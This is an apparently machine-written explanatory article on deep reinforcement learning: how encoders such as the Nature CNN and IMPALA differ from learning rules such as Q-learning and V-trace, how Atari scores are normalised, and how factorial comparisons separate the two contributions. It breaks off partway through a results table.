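# Encoder architecture and algorithmic progress in deep reinforcement learning, and how to measure what each contributes

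## The parts of a deep reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to act in an *environment* such as a video game, a maze or a simulated robot body. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions or estimates how good each one is. In an early landmark, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained one network design on seven Atari 2600 games from the screen image alone and beat all earlier methods on six of them. Agents have improved greatly since then, partly through better *learning rules*, which determine how experience changes the network's weights, and partly through better networks and better preparation of the images that go into them.

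### Observation, reward and return

At each time step, the agent receives an *observation*, chooses an action, and then receives a number called the *reward*. In an Atari game, the observation is a picture of the screen, the action is a joystick move, and the reward is the change in the game score. The agent's way of choosing actions is its *policy*.

An observation can contain less than the full *state* of the environment. For example, a still frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (Parker-Holder, Rajan et al., 2022), a survey of methods for tuning reinforcement learning agents automatically, therefore defines observation and state separately.

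The agent's goal is a high *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Researchers usually train an agent on one measure of reward and report another. Parker-Holder and colleagues point out that evaluations mostly report undiscounted rewards. Mnih and colleagues also replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training so that one step size would suit all the games, which meant the agents couldn't distinguish large rewards from small ones. They then scored the trained agents on the actual game points.

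### Q-learning, a learning rule in full

Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the highest expected return available to an agent that is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ now. If an agent knew this function it could play perfectly by taking the action with the highest value. The function obeys an identity, the *Bellman equation*:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. In words: the value of an action now is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Q-learning turns the identity into a procedure for improving a guess. Let $Q(s,a;\theta)$ be the network's current estimate, with weights $\theta$. After each step the update, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, write it, is

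$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\bigl(Y_t - Q(S_t,A_t;\theta_t)\bigr)\,\nabla_{\theta_t} Q(S_t,A_t;\theta_t), \qquad Y_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a;\theta_t).$$

$Y_t$ is the *target*, and the bracket is the error, which is the target minus the current estimate. The gradient $\nabla Q$ gives the direction to move each weight to raise the estimate, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. Suppose the network's estimate for an action is 2.0, the action earns a reward of 1, and the highest estimate in the next state is 3.0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97 and the error is 1.97, so the update adjusts the weights to raise that action's estimate.

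DQN (deep Q-network), the agent that grew out of the 2013 work, adds three components to this update. It stores the last million transitions in a *replay memory* and learns from random batches of 32, because consecutive frames are too alike to learn from in order. The 2015 *Nature* version also has a *target network*, a frozen copy $\theta^-$ of the weights, which the agent uses to compute the targets and refreshes every 10,000 steps. To explore, the agent plays a random move with probability $\varepsilon$, which falls from 1 to 0.1 early in training.

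A change to the learning rule can be very small on paper. Van Hasselt and colleagues noticed that taking the maximum over noisy estimates biases the target upwards, because the maximum favours whichever action the network happens to overrate. If all actions are really equal in value and the errors spread uniformly between −1 and 1, the expected bias with $m$ actions is $(m-1)/(m+1)$, or 0.89 with the 18 moves of the full Atari joystick. Their agent, Double DQN, picks the next action with the current weights but values it with the frozen copy:

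$$Y_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q\bigl(S_{t+1},\, \operatorname{argmax}_a Q(S_{t+1},a;\theta_t);\, \theta_t^-\bigr)$$

Their main comparison uses the same network, input and settings as DQN, so it isolates the effect of changing the learning rule about as well as any in the literature.

### Actor-critic learning

The other large family of learning rules trains two outputs. The *actor* gives a probability for each action, and the *critic* estimates $V(s)$, the return to expect from the present state. After each action, the agent compares the outcome (the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state) with the critic's prediction. The update makes the action more likely if the outcome was better than predicted and less likely if it was worse. It also moves the critic's estimate towards the outcome, much as in Q-learning. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used member of the family,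 limits how much the agent gains from changing an action's probability by a large amount in one round of updates. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) describes another member, an agent that runs on many machines at once. Some machines play while another learns, so by the time a stretch of play reaches the learner, the policy that produced it is several updates out of date. A method called V-trace corrects for this by weighting each step by how much more or less likely the current policy would be to take the same action, up to a maximum weight.

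The name IMPALA now refers both to this distributed agent with its V-trace rule and to the deeper of the two image networks in the same paper. Other researchers now use that network in agents without V-trace.

### One Atari screen, from pixels to joystick

The Atari emulator draws a colour picture of 210 × 160 pixels sixty times a second. The agent receives only every fourth frame and repeats its last action in between. Before a frame reaches the network, ordinary code turns it grey and shrinks it to 84 × 84, which cuts 100,800 numbers to 7,056. The code then stacks the four latest processed frames so that the input shows motion. Some of these choices were due to the tools of the time. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues shrank the frame to 110 × 84 and then cropped it to a square because their graphics code accepted only square images.

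The stack goes into the *encoder*, the layers that turn an image into features. Both standard encoders consist mainly of *convolutions*. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and records how strongly the patch under it matches the filter at each position. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at a time. The table shows how a frame passes through the encoder of the 2015 DQN paper, known as the Nature CNN (convolutional neural network). The filter counts, filter sizes and strides come from van Hasselt and colleagues, and the output sizes are calculated from them.

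| Stage | Output | Which part |
|---|---|---|
| Raw screen | 210 × 160 × 3 | Environment |
| Grey, shrink | 84 × 84 | Input processing |
| Stack four frames | 84 × 84 × 4 | Input processing |
| Convolution, 32 filters of 8 × 8, stride 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 | Encoder |
| Convolution, 64 filters of 4 × 4, stride 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 | Encoder |
| Convolution, 64 filters of 3 × 3, stride 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 | Encoder |
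| Flatten into one long list | 3,136 | Join between encoder and head |
| Dense layer | 512 | Head |
| Output layer | One value per action | Head |
| Take the best action, or sometimes a random one | One joystick move | Exploration |
| Store the step, compute target and error, adjust weights | New weights | Learning rule |

After every layer except the last, the network sets negative numbers to zero (the *ReLU* function). Without this step, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. A *dense* layer connects every input to every output, so it needs many weights. The one in the table has 3,136 × 512, or about 1.6 million, compared with about 78,000 in the three convolutional layers combined. So although the network is called convolutional, most of its weights are in the dense layer that connects the encoder to the head.

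Papers differ on whether that connection belongs to the encoder. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar and Castro, 2025) ends the encoder at the last convolution and treats everything after it as a separate group of dense layers. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) counts the first dense layer as part of the encoder. The table uses the first definition. The choice doesn't change what the network computes, but a claim such as "the gain came from the encoder" can be true under one definition and false under the other.

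Exploration is also hard to classify. It determines which experience the agent collects but not how the agent learns from it, so it falls outside the learning rule in the narrow sense, though most people would call it part of the algorithm.

The learning rule, in the last row of the table, propagates the error at the output backwards through the head and the encoder and adjusts the weights of both. This is how the encoder's filters come to respond to balls and paddles without labels. In Q-learning, as Mnih and colleagues stress, the targets depend on the network's own weights, whereas in supervised learning they are fixed before training begins. Changing the encoder therefore also changes the targets that the learning rule computes, even if the rule itself stays the same.

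### The IMPALA encoder

The second standard encoder is deeper, and describing it takes a few more terms. *Pooling* shrinks a feature map by replacing each small window with its largest value (max-pooling) or its mean (average pooling). A *residual connection* adds a layer's input to its output, so that the layer only has to learn a correction and the training signal has a short path back to the early layers. *Normalisation* layers rescale the numbers passing through a network to a standard mean and spread. Neither encoder has them in its usual form, but many later variants do.

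Trumpp and colleagues describe the IMPALA encoder as three blocks with 16, 32 and 32 channels (a channel is the output of one filter). Each block runs as follows:

1. One convolution sets the number of channels.
2. Max-pooling with stride 2 halves the height and width.
3. Two residual units follow, each with two convolutions and a connection that adds the unit's input to its result.

Each block therefore has five convolutions and the network has fifteen, which is why it is usually called "15-layer". The network then flattens the last block's output and passes it to a dense layer of 256 units. For the 64 × 64 colour images of the Procgen games, the maps shrink from 64 to 32, 16 and then 8 pixels a side, so flattening gives 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 numbers. Trumpp and colleagues report 626,256 parameters for the complete agent network, which is the exact total if every filter is 3 × 3. The fifteen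 convolutions have only 97,600 of these. The 256-unit dense layer has 84%, and the earlier Nature CNN also has most of its parameters in its dense layer.

Espeholt and colleagues tested a shallower network in the same paper, with two convolutional layers for their 3D tasks and three for Atari. The deeper network scored higher. For the 3D tasks, they also put an LSTM, a layer that carries memory from one step to the next, between the encoder and the outputs.

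An agent's encoder can also change while its name stays the same. The 2013 DQN had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a dense layer of 256 units. The 2015 DQN had three convolutional layers, a dense layer of 512 units, and a target network. The two agents therefore differ in encoder, head and learning rule.

### The benchmarks

*Atari* is the oldest and most common test. The Arcade Learning Environment provides a single interface to several dozen Atari 2600 games. Papers report results on 49, 57 or 60 of them, usually with a separate agent trained on each game for 200 million frames. A popular low-data version, Atari 100K, uses 26 games and about two hours of play in each. The games are deterministic, so an agent could memorise a winning sequence of moves. Researchers counter this by starting each episode with a random number of idle steps, by starting from positions that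 a human player reached, or by making the controls unreliable. As is typical of recent work, *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses "sticky" actions, where the emulator has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of the one the agent chose.

These details affect scores a lot. DQN's published median human-normalised score (explained below) over 49 games is 93.5% with random idle starts and five minutes of play, but 47.5% with human starting positions and up to thirty minutes of play.

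*Procgen* has 16 games with program-generated levels and tests whether an agent has learned the game or only the levels it trained on. The agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps in the easy setting, or 1,000 levels for 100 million steps in the hard setting, and researchers then test it on the full range of levels. *DeepMind Lab* is a 3D world that the agent sees in the first person. Its standard set, DMLab-30, mixes navigation, laser tag, memory tests and tasks with written instructions. *DeepMind Control* is a collection of simulated bodies, from a pole on a cart to a walking humanoid, in which the actions are continuous forces at the joints. Plain Q-learning needs a short list of actions to take a maximum over, so most agents for DeepMind Control use actor-critic methods instead. These agents can take either joint positions or a camera image as input, and they need an image encoder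 only for the camera image.

### The human-normalised score

A good score in Pong is 20 and a good score in Atlantis is in the hundreds of thousands, so raw points can't be averaged across games. The usual remedy rescales each game:

$$\text{score}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{agent}} - \text{score}_{\text{random}}}{\text{score}_{\text{human}} - \text{score}_{\text{random}}}$$

Random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post on the 2015 agent, describes the player as a professional games tester. For Pong, van Hasselt and colleagues list −20.7 for random play, 9.3 for the human and 18.9 for DQN, so DQN scores (18.9 + 20.7) / (9.3 + 20.7) = 39.6 / 30 = 132%.

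The percentage depends on its reference scores, which vary between papers. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives a human Pong score of 14.6, which lowers the same DQN result to 112%. The discrepancy is larger in Boxing, where the human reference is 4.3 in one table and 12.1 in the other, so DQN's 71.8 points come to either 1,708% or 598%. Both papers trace their references to the DQN team. It helps to check that the denominators match before comparing percentages from different papers.

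Boxing also shows how one game can dominate an average. DQN's mean over the 49 games is 241%, far above its median. Recent papers therefore prefer medians or the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores. DMLab-30 caps each task's score at 100% to limit this effect. Procgen sets the top of its scale at the highest possible score instead of a human score.

Van Hasselt and colleagues' results show how such a number can combine the effects of several changes. From human starting positions, changing the target alone raised the median from DQN's 47.5% to 88.4%. A tuned version of Double DQN then reached 116.7%. It refreshed the target network less often (a change to the learning rule), explored less (exploration), and gave all the action values one shared bias term in the output layer (the head). The summary table gives only the combined result of these three changes.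 Most papers change more than this between the old agent and the new one, often including the encoder and the input processing, so a higher score alone doesn't show how much each part contributed.

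## Deciding whether an encoder change counts as algorithmic

*Hadamax Encoding* (Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet, 2025) gave an existing Atari agent a new image encoder and raised its median human-normalised score by 80%, without changing its learning rule or settings. The paper describes this as one of the biggest recorded "non-algorithmic" improvements over a recent baseline. A forecaster tracking AI progress would count the same result as algorithmic. Both labels are correct, because studies of AI progress use "algorithmic" in a broader sense that includes encoders, while the narrow sense used in reinforcement learning excludes them.

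### The narrow usage

Reinforcement learning researchers mostly use "algorithm" to mean only the learning rule, including its targets, losses and corrections. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) introduced a new network for Atari agents in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They stressed that it required no change to the underlying algorithm, and they trained it with learning rules that others had already published. Kooi and colleagues use the word the same way when they write that algorithmic innovations have driven most of the progress on Atari while the networks have stayed simple.

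Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) turned the distinction into a taxonomy in *Dopamine*, a software framework for reinforcement learning research, classifying each kind of research by what it needs from code. In their taxonomy, algorithmic research improves the procedures that drive learning and behaviour. Examples include double DQN and prioritised replay, in which the agent relearns more often from the stored steps that it predicted badly. Architecture research deals with how an agent's components fit together.

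Those components include the neural network, the replay memory, the target network and the Atari-specific preprocessing, so "architecture" in this taxonomy is broader than network architecture. Castro and colleagues classify even the target network as architecture, although its output is used in the learning rule's formula. They separated architectural from algorithmic research for a practical reason. An algorithmic idea can be a change to one equation, which is easiest to try in short, simple code, while a new arrangement of components affects whole branches of a program. They also say that their categories overlap, so the taxonomy doesn't settle how to classify any particular encoder.

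### The broad usage

Studies of AI progress start from cost: how much less does it take to get the same result than it used to? Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the arithmetic operations it takes to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012. By 2019 the count had fallen 44-fold. They credit sparser connections, batch normalisation, residual connections, automated architecture search and better-chosen network sizes. Nearly all of that is network design. (They ran only a few ablations, so the list is their informed opinion more than a measurement.)

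Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, call an algorithm or architecture twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, let the saving vary with scale. If the old method uses compute $C$ and the new one matches it with $C/f(C)$, then $f(C)$ is the *compute-equivalent gain*. They count architecture, normalisation, optimisers and the balance between data and parameters as part of the algorithm. They estimate that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers makes up 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale at 2023 compute levels. The exact share depends on a long extrapolation from small experiments, but a definition without architecture would leave out most of the progress they account for.

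Whether better data counts is less settled. Many estimates treat algorithmic progress as whatever growth in capability compute doesn't explain, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares to the way economists estimate productivity growth. That remainder includes gains from better training data, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) prefers the term "software progress" and calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effect of data from that of model recipes by training combinations of old and new recipes and text collections. From 2019 to 2025, better recipes reduced the compute needed 3.7-fold and better data reduced it 12-fold. They put architecture on the recipe side, among the "algorithmic tweaks". Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*,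 also counts new architectures as actual algorithmic progress. Architecture is therefore included under both the definitions that count data and those that don't.

Reinforcement learning adds a complication, because an agent uses up experience as well as compute. Hernandez and Brown split their saving into fewer passes over the data and less arithmetic per pass. EfficientNet, the best network they measured, needed 22 times fewer passes at half the cost each, which gives the factor of 44. The same split works for an agent:

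$$\text{compute gain} = \frac{\text{frames}_{\text{old}}}{\text{frames}_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{\text{compute per frame}_{\text{old}}}{\text{compute per frame}_{\text{new}}}$$

Kooi and colleagues modified PQN (parallelised Q-network), a simplified descendant of DQN. With its original encoder, PQN needs around 260 million frames to overtake Rainbow, a strong Atari agent from 2017. With the new encoder, it needs around 90 million, about 2.9 times fewer. But the new encoder computes two parallel versions of each layer and multiplies them together, so each frame requires more arithmetic and the saving in compute must be smaller than 2.9 times.

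### Four questions about a change

Four questions sort most cases:

1. Does the change alter the target, the loss, or how much each piece of experience counts in the loss? If it does, it changes the learning rule and is algorithmic in the narrow sense. What matters here is the formula and not the numbers it produces, which shift with any new encoder.
2. Could someone move the change, as it is, to an agent with another learning rule? If so, it is separate from the rule and deserves its own measurement.
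3. Does it add compute or data? In the broad sense, a change counts as progress only if it lowers the total cost of reaching a given score, in whichever resource the claim names.
4. Does it encode knowledge of the benchmark? A change that exploits some fact about Atari can save frames on Atari and do nothing anywhere else. It needs a label of its own under either usage.

The second question needs care because researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from portability. Wang and colleagues argue that their network is separate from the algorithm because it works with many algorithms. Castro and colleagues describe algorithmic research as not tied to a particular agent architecture, and they list the same network as an algorithm. So we need to specify whether a change is portable between learning rules, which means it isn't part of a rule, or between networks, which means it isn't part of a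 network.

The case is even stronger if someone has moved the encoder to another agent. Kooi and colleagues put theirs into C51, which has a different loss, kept C51's settings, and saw a gain of about 70% on a ten-game subset of Atari. That is good evidence of portability, though C51 is also a relative of DQN, and an actor-critic agent would be a harder test.

A setting that Castro and colleagues examine shows why the questions have to be about formulas rather than where the code sits. DQN's designers treated each lost life as the end of an episode in the replay memory. At the end of an episode there is no next state to value, so the target shrinks from $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ to $r$. Dopamine puts this setting in its Atari preprocessing, but the setting changes the target. It also depends on a feature of the benchmark, the life counter in these games. Castro and colleagues found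 that it can change reported scores dramatically.

The table covers the harder cases. Its last column shows only whether each change counts as algorithmic progress in the narrow sense, because any of them can count in the broad sense if it reduces the total resources needed to reach a given score.

| Change | Alters target or loss? | Moves to other learning rules? | Added cost | Narrow sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
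| Dueling network | No | Yes, if they learn action values | A second stream in the head | Non-algorithmic |
| Distributional output | Yes | No | Many outputs per action | Algorithmic, with a new head |
| Recurrent memory | No | Yes, but replay needs changes | Training over sequences | Non-algorithmic, apart from the replay changes |
| Layer normalisation | No | Yes | Little | Non-algorithmic |
| Dropping the target network | Yes | Only to rules that have one | None | Algorithmic |
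| Random image shifts | Depends on the version | Yes | Little | Usually non-algorithmic |
| Wider encoder | No | Yes | Much compute | Non-algorithmic |

### Dueling networks

In many game states the choice of action hardly matters. In the driving game Enduro, steering left or right is important only when a collision is close. Wang and colleagues therefore split the head of the network into two streams. One estimates the value of the state, $V(s)$, and the other estimates the *advantage* of each action, $A(s,a)$, which is how much better or worse that action is than the rest. A final step combines them into ordinary action values, where $n$ is the number of actions:

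$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Bigl(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Bigr)$$

Suppose the state value is 15 and the raw advantages of three actions are 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Subtracting the mean advantage, 0.2, gives action values of 15.3, 14.9 and 14.8. The subtraction determines how the action values are split into a state value and advantages. Without it, the network could add 10 to the state value, subtract 10 from every advantage, and produce the same action values.

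Each update to a plain network trains the output for one action, while in a dueling network it also trains the state value, which all the actions share. The differences between action values can be tiny compared with the state value. In Seaquest, after training with Double DQN, the average gap between the best and second-best actions was about 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. With gaps this small, a little noise in separate estimates can reorder the actions.

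Wang and colleagues built the combining formula as a layer of the network, though it may look like part of the algorithm. The network outputs the usual list of action values, and Double DQN trains the whole network with its usual target and loss. By the questions above, a dueling network is a change to the architecture of the head.

"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" also includes the control that such a claim needs. The single-stream network was retrained with the same cap on gradient size and a larger dense layer, which gave it roughly as many parameters as the dueling network. The dueling network reached a median score of 151.5% over 57 games, compared with 132.6% for the matched single-stream network. The earlier single-stream result was 117.8%, so almost half of the apparent gain over it came from the retraining, mostly from the gradient cap, according to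 the paper. From human starting positions, the gap between the matched networks was much smaller, with 117.1% for the dueling network and 114.1% for the single-stream network.

The literature nonetheless often counts dueling as an algorithm. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combines it with five other changes to DQN. The paper describes dueling as a neural network architecture but calls all six changes "extensions to the DQN algorithm", and Castro and colleagues call them "six algorithmic improvements". Even Wang and colleagues write of combining dueling with "other" algorithmic improvements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, uses safer wording and lists the dueling architecture as one of six "DQN improvements".

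Only three of Rainbow's six parts change just the learning rule: double Q-learning, prioritised replay, and multi-step targets, which add up several rewards before using the network's estimate. The distributional part changes both the learning rule and the network's head, and another part adds trainable noise to the dense layers to make the agent explore. Rainbow's results therefore reflect changes to the architecture as well as better learning rules.

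### Distributional outputs and recurrent memory

DQN predicts a single expected return for each action, while a distributional agent predicts how likely various returns are. For every action, Rainbow's head assigns a probability to each of 51 evenly spaced values from −10 to 10, so a game with 18 actions needs 918 outputs instead of 18. To form a target, the agent takes the predicted distribution for the next state, shrinks it by the discount factor, shifts it by the reward, and spreads the result back onto the 51 values. The loss measures how far the prediction is from this target.

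Kooi and colleagues describe the 51-probability head as an enhancement of the output layer, while Castro and colleagues count it as algorithmic because it brings a new loss. In the narrow sense, the new loss does make the change algorithmic. The 51 probabilities serve no purpose under DQN's ordinary squared error, which compares single numbers. A researcher could separate the effects of the head and the loss by training the same head with the old loss, applied to the mean of its distribution. Any gain that remained would come from the architecture.

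Recurrent memory is hard to classify for a different reason. Adding an LSTM layer between encoder and head changes neither the target nor the loss, and agents with quite different learning rules can use one, but it can also require a decision about how the agent learns from experience. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, trained recurrent versions of both PQN and the actor-critic method PPO on Craftax, an open-ended survival game. These agents learn from recent stretches of play, so adding the layer is straightforward. In an agent with a replay memory, the layer's internal state at each stored step came from an older version of the network, so the designer has to decide whether to store that state, recompute it or discard it. A paper that adds recurrent memory to a replay agent has therefore usually changed more than the network.

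### Layer normalisation in PQN

PQN is the hardest case, because a network layer lets the designers remove part of the learning rule. In Q-learning the same weights produce the estimate and the target, so an update that raises one can raise the other, and both may keep rising without limit. DQN computes the target with a frozen copy of the network, which keeps the target fixed for a while but means learning from outdated values. Gallici and colleagues removed the frozen copy and added *layer normalisation*, which normalises a layer's outputs separately for each input.

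They also proved why this can work. Write $x$ for a state and action, $x'$ for the pair that follows, and $v$ for any direction in which the weights could move. One condition for stable learning is

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v^\top \nabla Q(x'))\,(v^\top \nabla Q(x))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(v^\top \nabla Q(x))^2\bigr] < 0.$$

The left-hand term reflects how strongly a step in direction $v$ moves the target along with the estimate, and the term after the minus sign reflects how far the step moves the estimate itself. Training is stable only if the estimate moves more than the target. Q-learning learns about one policy from data gathered by another, so the left-hand term is not generally guaranteed to stay small. Layer normalisation keeps it small by bounding the size of the features, whichever policy produced the data. Stability also depends on a condition on the network's curvature, and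 the amount by which this condition can be violated shrinks as the normalised layer gets wider.

The theorem shows that learning in a simplified network converges without a target network, given a wide enough layer and a small penalty on large weights. It does not specify how wide the layer must be. In the experiments, normalisation was enough without the penalty everywhere except in Baird's counterexample, a small problem designed to make this kind of learning diverge.

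Adding a normalisation layer does not change the formulas for the target and loss, and other agents can use the layer too. Removing the target network changes the target, because the current weights $\theta$ replace the frozen $\theta^-$. PQN therefore combines an architecture change with a learning-rule change that it makes possible, and the record should list the two separately. Gallici and colleagues include normalisation among PQN's "algorithmic components", which is fair for the agent as a whole but misleading for the layer.

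Unlike DQN, PQN also blends one-step and longer-range targets, which did significantly better than one-step targets alone, and it learns from many copies of a game running in parallel instead of from a large replay memory. The gap between DQN and PQN therefore can't be attributed to layer normalisation alone.

When we make a broad claim of progress, we also need to specify whether we mean training time or the amount of experience needed. PQN needs slightly more frames than Rainbow to reach the same median score, but Gallici and colleagues estimate that it trains about 50 times faster.

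### Random shifts and wider encoders

A random shift moves a training image by a few pixels so that the network can't rely on exact positions. If the agent shifts only the images it feeds to the network, the formulas stay the same and the change is input processing. If it also averages its targets over several shifted copies of the next image, it has changed the target. Both versions can go by the same name, so one has to check the equations to tell them apart. The technique assumes that a small shift leaves the right action unchanged. This is true of many camera images and screens, so the technique is much less specific to Atari than counting lives is.

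Widening an encoder, which means using more filters per layer in the same design, is not algorithmic in the narrow sense because it leaves the learning rule unchanged. BBF, an agent known for its results on Atari 100K, uses a widened IMPALA encoder. Widening is harder to classify in the broad sense. Four times as many filters require about sixteen times the arithmetic in every convolution after the first, because the layer's inputs and outputs both grow fourfold. An encoder widened this much could therefore learn from half as many frames and still use far more compute.

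Authors who use the broad sense of "algorithmic" classify changes in network size differently. Hernandez and Brown count plain scaling-up as compute, but they count choosing the right size as algorithmic, such as shrinking a ResNet-50 to suit AlexNet's level of accuracy, which made training 2.1 times as efficient. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, counts larger networks as extra compute use, not algorithmic improvement. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, reports algorithmic progress at fixed data and size, which excludes widening. "Algorithmic progress in the broad sense" is therefore too vague to describe the gain from a wider encoder, and a claim should give the frames and the compute.

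### Choosing a usage

The narrow usage suits anyone who wants to know why an agent improved. Wang and colleagues tested their network in a small maze where they could calculate the true action values. They varied only the network, keeping the policy and the learning rule fixed, so the results are easy to interpret. With five actions, the dueling and single-stream networks learned about equally fast. When they added actions that did nothing, up to a total of twenty, the dueling network learned faster. This experiment would be harder to describe if one term covered both the network and the learning rule. The drawback of the narrow usage is that the label "non-algorithmic" can make an 80% gain sound incidental.

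The size of a compute saving matters more than its source to people who pay for training or forecast what others will be able to train. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares gains in algorithmic efficiency to owning more hardware. Epoch AI points out that if a capability takes less compute, developers can reach it sooner and more of them can afford it. This is true whether the saving comes from the learning target or from a pooling layer.

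The broad usage also has weaknesses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that an efficiency figure doesn't separate better algorithms from better data. It also warns that the figure doesn't show whether the best achievable score has improved, since the compute needed to score 50% can fall every year while the best score stays at 75%. The figure also depends on the point of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of increasingly large language models can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM and not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

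The narrow usage works better for measuring what an encoder contributes, because that requires separating the encoder from the learning rule. The broad usage can then describe the saving. For example, Kooi and colleagues gave PQN a new encoder and left its learning rule unchanged. This raised its median score by 80% at 200 million frames and let it overtake Rainbow with about a third of the frames. A reinforcement learning researcher can call this a non-algorithmic gain, and a forecaster can call it algorithmic progress, without disagreeing about the facts.

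## Crossing encoders with learning rules to separate their effects

A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), an older distributed agent, reaches a median human-normalised score of 54.9% over 57 Atari games with a shallow encoder. IMPALA reaches 191.8% with a deep encoder, a 3.5-fold gain. Because both the agent and the encoder changed, we can't tell from these two scores how much of the gain came from the encoder. It could be all of the gain, none of it, or even more than all of it if the change of agent lowered the score.

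Espeholt and colleagues also trained the other two combinations, A3C with the deep encoder and IMPALA with the shallow one. With all four scores, we can split the gain between the encoder and the agent. On Atari, the encoder contributed somewhat more than the agent. On a set of 3D tasks in the same paper, the agent contributed more.

### When the network changes along with the learning rule

Most papers don't test mixed combinations of encoders and learning rules. Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022), in *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*, listed nine methods that pay an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Five use IMPALA as the base agent, and in all five the actor and the critic share a convolutional network with an LSTM. Three use PPO, and in all three the actor and the critic have separate networks with no LSTM.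 The network and the learning rule both change between these two groups, so comparing their published scores can't separate the two effects.

Two of these methods, RIDE and RAPID, solve the same tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid mazes. RIDE uses IMPALA with convolutional layers, while RAPID uses PPO with two small dense layers. Andres and colleagues point out that these differences make it hard to attribute the methods' results to any particular cause.

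They then compared several methods, all with PPO as the base agent and the same network design. RIDE's designers had presented it as better than ICM, the earlier method it modifies. Under equal conditions, ICM learned faster in almost all cases, though it varied more between runs and failed completely on some tasks.

### The two-by-two comparison

A *factorial comparison* runs every combination of the options under study. Two encoders and two agents give four combinations, or cells. The score of a cell is $y_{ea}$, where $e$ is 0 for the old encoder and 1 for the new one, and $a$ is 0 for the old agent and 1 for the new one. The old system scores $y_{00}$ and the new system scores $y_{11}$.

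The encoder now has two measurable effects, one with each agent: $y_{10} - y_{00}$ with the old agent and $y_{11} - y_{01}$ with the new one. The *main effect* of the encoder is their average, and the main effect of the agent is the same thing the other way round:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(y_{10} - y_{00}) + (y_{11} - y_{01})\bigr], \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(y_{01} - y_{00}) + (y_{11} - y_{10})\bigr]$$

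The *interaction* is the difference between the encoder's two effects:

$$I = (y_{11} - y_{01}) - (y_{10} - y_{00}) = y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}$$

If $I$ is zero, the encoder adds the same amount whichever agent it is in. If $I$ is positive, the two changes are worth more together than the sum of what each is worth alone. The formula is symmetrical, so it also gives the amount by which the agent's effect depends on the encoder. (Many statistics textbooks halve this quantity, so it is worth checking which version a paper uses.)

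If a team upgrades the encoder first and the agent second, the encoder gets credit for $y_{10} - y_{00}$. If the team upgrades the agent first, the encoder gets credit for $y_{11} - y_{01}$. Neither order is more correct, and the main effect $E$ is the average of these two differences, just as $A$ is the same average for the agent. The two main effects always add up to the total gain, $E + A = y_{11} - y_{00}$, so we can state them as shares of it. Game theorists call this division the Shapley value. It gives each change half of the interaction, which is a convention, and a reader may prefer to see the interaction listed separately.

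A factorial comparison also uses training runs more efficiently, because all four cells contribute to the estimates of both $E$ and $A$. *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with a weight-loss experiment in which every participant counts towards both the effect of keeping a food diary and the effect of home visits. The usual alternative is to run the old system unchanged, then with only the new encoder, then with only the new agent. That design needs six runs to match the precision of four factorial runs, and it still can't detect an interaction.

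### The Atari-57 result

For the Atari comparison, Espeholt and colleagues trained a separate agent on each game for 200 million frames. They scored each one over 200 episodes that began with up to 30 idle steps. Neither network has an LSTM here. These are the median scores over the 57 games, with the effects worked out from them:

| | Shallow encoder | Deep encoder | Effect of the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
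| A3C | 54.9% | 117.9% | +63.0 points, or × 2.15 |
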